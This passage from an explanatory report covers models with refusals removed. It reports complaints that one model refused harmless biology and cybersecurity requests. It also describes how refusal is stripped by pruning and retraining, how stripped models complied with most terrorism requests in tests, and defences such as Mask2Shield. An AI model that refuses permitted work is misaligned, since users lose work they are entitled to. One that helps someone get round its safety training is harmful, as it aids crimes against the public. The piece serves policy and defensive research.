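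These figures probably understate how fast the gap grows, because guessing gives a score of 25% on WMDP. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 40% for the smallest model and about 80% for the largest, so the gap in the example above would double instead of growing by about half.

The product is still a rough guide, because its accuracy figure comes from questions milder than the requests it is supposed to describe. Nobody checked whether the answers about weapons from models with refusals removed were correct, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is too high if models know less about dangerous subjects than about the milder ones. One of their two methods for removing refusals also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the other had little effect.

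### Can pruning make a model more harmful?

Pochinkov and Schoots argued that pruning is unlikely to produce a system more harmful than the original, because it can't strengthen a skill. The safety-gap results support that reason, since models with their refusals removed scored about the same on hazardous biology as the original models. Removing refusals therefore doesn't seem to teach a model anything new.

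Removing weights from a model can make it more dangerous, because harm depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests as well as on the knowledge it contains. Wei and colleagues only removed weights, and the models went from refusing every harmful request to refusing fewer than one in ten. The modified models contained no new knowledge, but they were more likely to help someone commit a crime.

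Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse some of them. A chat model whose refusals have been pruned away still follows instructions, so it can be more helpful to a criminal than the pretrained model, which had no safety training. Pruning therefore does more than return the model to its pretrained state. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 for harmfulness before any tampering, while its pretrained version scored 0.31, probably because it was poor at following instructions.

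The difference between chat and pretrained models varies by model family. After tampering, Llama's chat models usually gave somewhat more harmful answers than its pretrained models, apparently because the answers were of higher quality. In Qwen3, the pretrained models usually gave the more harmful answers.

Pruning away a model's refusals is unlikely to give it a dangerous skill that it lacked. It is hard for developers to control whether a published model refuses harmful requests, but they can still limit its dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data. If a model has almost no knowledge of a subject, removing its refusals exposes very little.

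### Stripped models in circulation

By May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's reporting in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The total number of models with refusals removed is higher, because the count covers only one family of methods. But many of the listings may be versions of the same few models, and the count doesn't show how many people use them.

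The work has become easier, which partly explains the increase. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of an AI security company, told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist and that ordinary users can now do it themselves.

In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, tested 27 models in a pilot on requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models had had their refusal removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few to represent the thousands with refusal removed, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

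The intact models were also far from safe. Across all 27, only 57% of replies were full refusals. Compliance was 17% when testers said they wanted to cause harm and 42% when they said the request was for research. Removing refusal therefore makes less difference for a user who can invent a plausible excuse.

Some companies now sell access to models whose refusals have been removed. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Californian startup that did this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The startup launched its version in August 2026, the same month Z.ai released the original, and says the model's reasoning and coding are unchanged. Customers of a paid service like this don't need the powerful computers that very large models require. The provider could also check its customers and monitor their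 requests, unlike someone who gives the weights away.

### Why people want models that don't refuse

Security researchers have the clearest need for models without refusal, because many models won't help them write exploits or test a company's defences. The startup advertises its model for such work. Schwartz also thinks these models can help catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

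Other users are tired of unwarranted refusals. Wright reports that after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. As models get better at technical work, users lose more from these mistaken refusals.

Refusal can also serve political censorship. Some Chinese models decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, for example, and a historian has good reason to want that refusal removed. But removing it may not be enough, because if a model learned a false account of an event, it will then give that account more readily.

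Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this stifles thought. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Companies could address some of these complaints without giving up refusal, by making their models refuse fewer harmless requests or by giving vetted security workers a less restricted model, as Anthropic does. Vetted access wouldn't satisfy Weidmann, because the company would still decide who qualifies. It also wouldn't help someone who needs to keep sensitive data on their own computer.

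But few of these users need a model that agrees to everything. A historian who wants to ask about Tiananmen Square doesn't need one that will help with explosives. A spokesperson for the startup told Wright that even its models won't write about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. Any company that rules out some requests is also deciding what is acceptable, so the disagreement is over which requests models should refuse and who should decide.

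### How much misuse there is

Evidence of misuse is anecdotal. Michigan Public reported that users on the social network X said they had made pornography with models whose refusals had been removed, and that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. It also reported that someone on a cybercrime forum recommended a tool that removes refusals to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. The first two cases are people's own claims, which may be boasts, and nobody knows whether the forum user took the advice.

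None of these cases shows that a stripped model enabled a crime that would otherwise have failed. Ordinary chatbots have also helped people plan violence, according to the same report, and some of the information is available through a search engine. To estimate the extra harm, researchers would have to know what the same people could have done without a stripped model.

The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because misuse of these models is hard to detect. They run on the user's own computer, often without an internet connection, so the developer can't see how they are used. A company that runs a chatbot can search its records for misuse and report what it finds, but nobody has such records for a downloaded model.

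Hunter worries more about the encouragement models give than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some models with refusal removed respond enthusiastically to violent plans, and he fears what that might do to someone with no other company. WMDP scores don't measure this danger, and removing dangerous knowledge wouldn't prevent it, because it doesn't depend on a model's knowledge.

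In cybersecurity, defenders may still have an advantage. Security researchers told NPR that companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker open-weight models. The advantage is temporary, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models.

### Making refusal harder to remove

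If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on a small part of the model, one response is to spread it more widely. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) temporarily disables the neurons most closely linked to refusal during training and teaches the model to refuse without them, so other neurons have to learn the behaviour too. To keep the model from refusing everything, the method also trains it to match the original model's answers to harmless requests.

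This deliberately creates the backups that make a capability hard to remove. A developer would like the ability to produce harmful answers to be concentrated in a few weights, where it is easy to delete, and refusal to be spread throughout the model. Judging by Orgad and colleagues' results, ordinary alignment training seems to achieve only the first.

Ying and colleagues tested the defence on ten model configurations with 313 harmful prompts. Attacks that prune neurons succeeded on between 80 and 279 of the prompts before the training, and on between 1 and 44 afterwards. The researchers let the attacker search the defended model again for the neurons behind refusal, which is a fairer test than repeating the old attack. In one small Qwen model, heavier pruning broke the model's output before it brought back the harmful answers. Developers want this outcome because a broken model is useless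 to the attacker.

The defence generally preserved the models' other abilities, though Google's Gemma models lost more of theirs than the rest. The larger weakness is that Ying and colleagues assumed an attacker who only prunes neurons, and didn't test whether refusal survives retraining or other kinds of edit. Freezing the weights behind refusal hardly slowed retraining in Wei and colleagues' experiments, and the defences in *TamperBench* mostly failed against retraining, so this one would probably fail too.

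Saad Hossain, who led the *TamperBench* study, concludes in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't seem strong enough to guarantee a published model will stay safe. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla adds that open-weight models are still essential to research and accountability. *TamperBench* depended on them, since outsiders can't run its tests on a model whose weights are secret.

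### Testing models before release

Since developers can't yet prevent tampering, they could at least test what it would expose. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, but it was an exception. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their open-weight models and found no sign that any of them had tested for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed. Without such tests, developers can miss a widening safety gap, because intact models' scores can stay low from one generation to the next while the abilities behind their refusals grow.

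Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try to remove its refusals before release and publish the outcome. But we can mostly predict from *TamperBench* that the attempt will succeed. It would be more useful to test what the modified model lets people do that they can't already do with existing models and a search engine. The developer could then decide whether to publish the weights, restrict access to them, or remove some of the model's knowledge first.

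In August 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme in which the largest American developers give the government new models to check before release. A check before release matters most for open-source models, but according to Wright the scheme exempts all of them.

### What hosts can do

Companies that host models, such as Hugging Face, can restrict those trained specifically for harm. A model with refusal removed would be harder to judge, because security researchers and criminals might both download it. Instead of deleting such models, a host could ask users to identify themselves or leave the models out of its search results.

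These measures would mainly stop casual users. Copies already downloaded would remain, other websites could host them, and anyone with the original weights could remove refusal again. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available in case Hugging Face removes abliterated models. Companies that run these models for paying customers are easier to regulate, since they have a place of business and can see what their customers ask.

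### Bills in Congress

In April 2026, researchers demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Several bills on powerful AI models followed that year, dealing mainly with the companies that develop the models. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such an order can work when a model runs on one company's servers, but not when there are copies on thousands of private computers.

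The power to block a model before its release would be more useful for open weights. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with this power in September. The bill would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December three other proposals included a power to block dangerous models. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

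| Proposal | Who would test the models | How it would control them |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

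Regulators with these powers could require tests with the refusals removed, and *TamperBench* suggests they should. If they tested only the intact model, they might approve weights that become dangerous within days. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. American law also has limited reach over a company like Z.ai, which publishes its models from China.

The bills may also fail to cover the people who remove refusals from models. The original FRONTIER Act applies to developers above certain levels of computing, revenue and spending, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in a House committee. One of its supporters said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone. A startup that removes the refusals from someone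 else's model would presumably not be covered.

The same bill would also require officials to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. These criteria would matter more if lawmakers extended the rules to people who alter other companies' models. Criteria based on the model's behaviour would cover the removal of refusal, but criteria based on the size of the change could miss it, because removing refusal can take very little computing and change only a small share of the weights.

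Many companies oppose any restrictions on open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against a ban or limit that the administration was reportedly considering because of competition from China. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic didn't sign, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Masnick thinks such limits would do the wider AI industry more harm than good. Anthropic says it doesn't want a ban either, but its critics suspect that the conditions it favours would amount to one. If open-weight models had to stay safe after tampering, then judging by *TamperBench*, no capable model would yet qualify through refusal alone.
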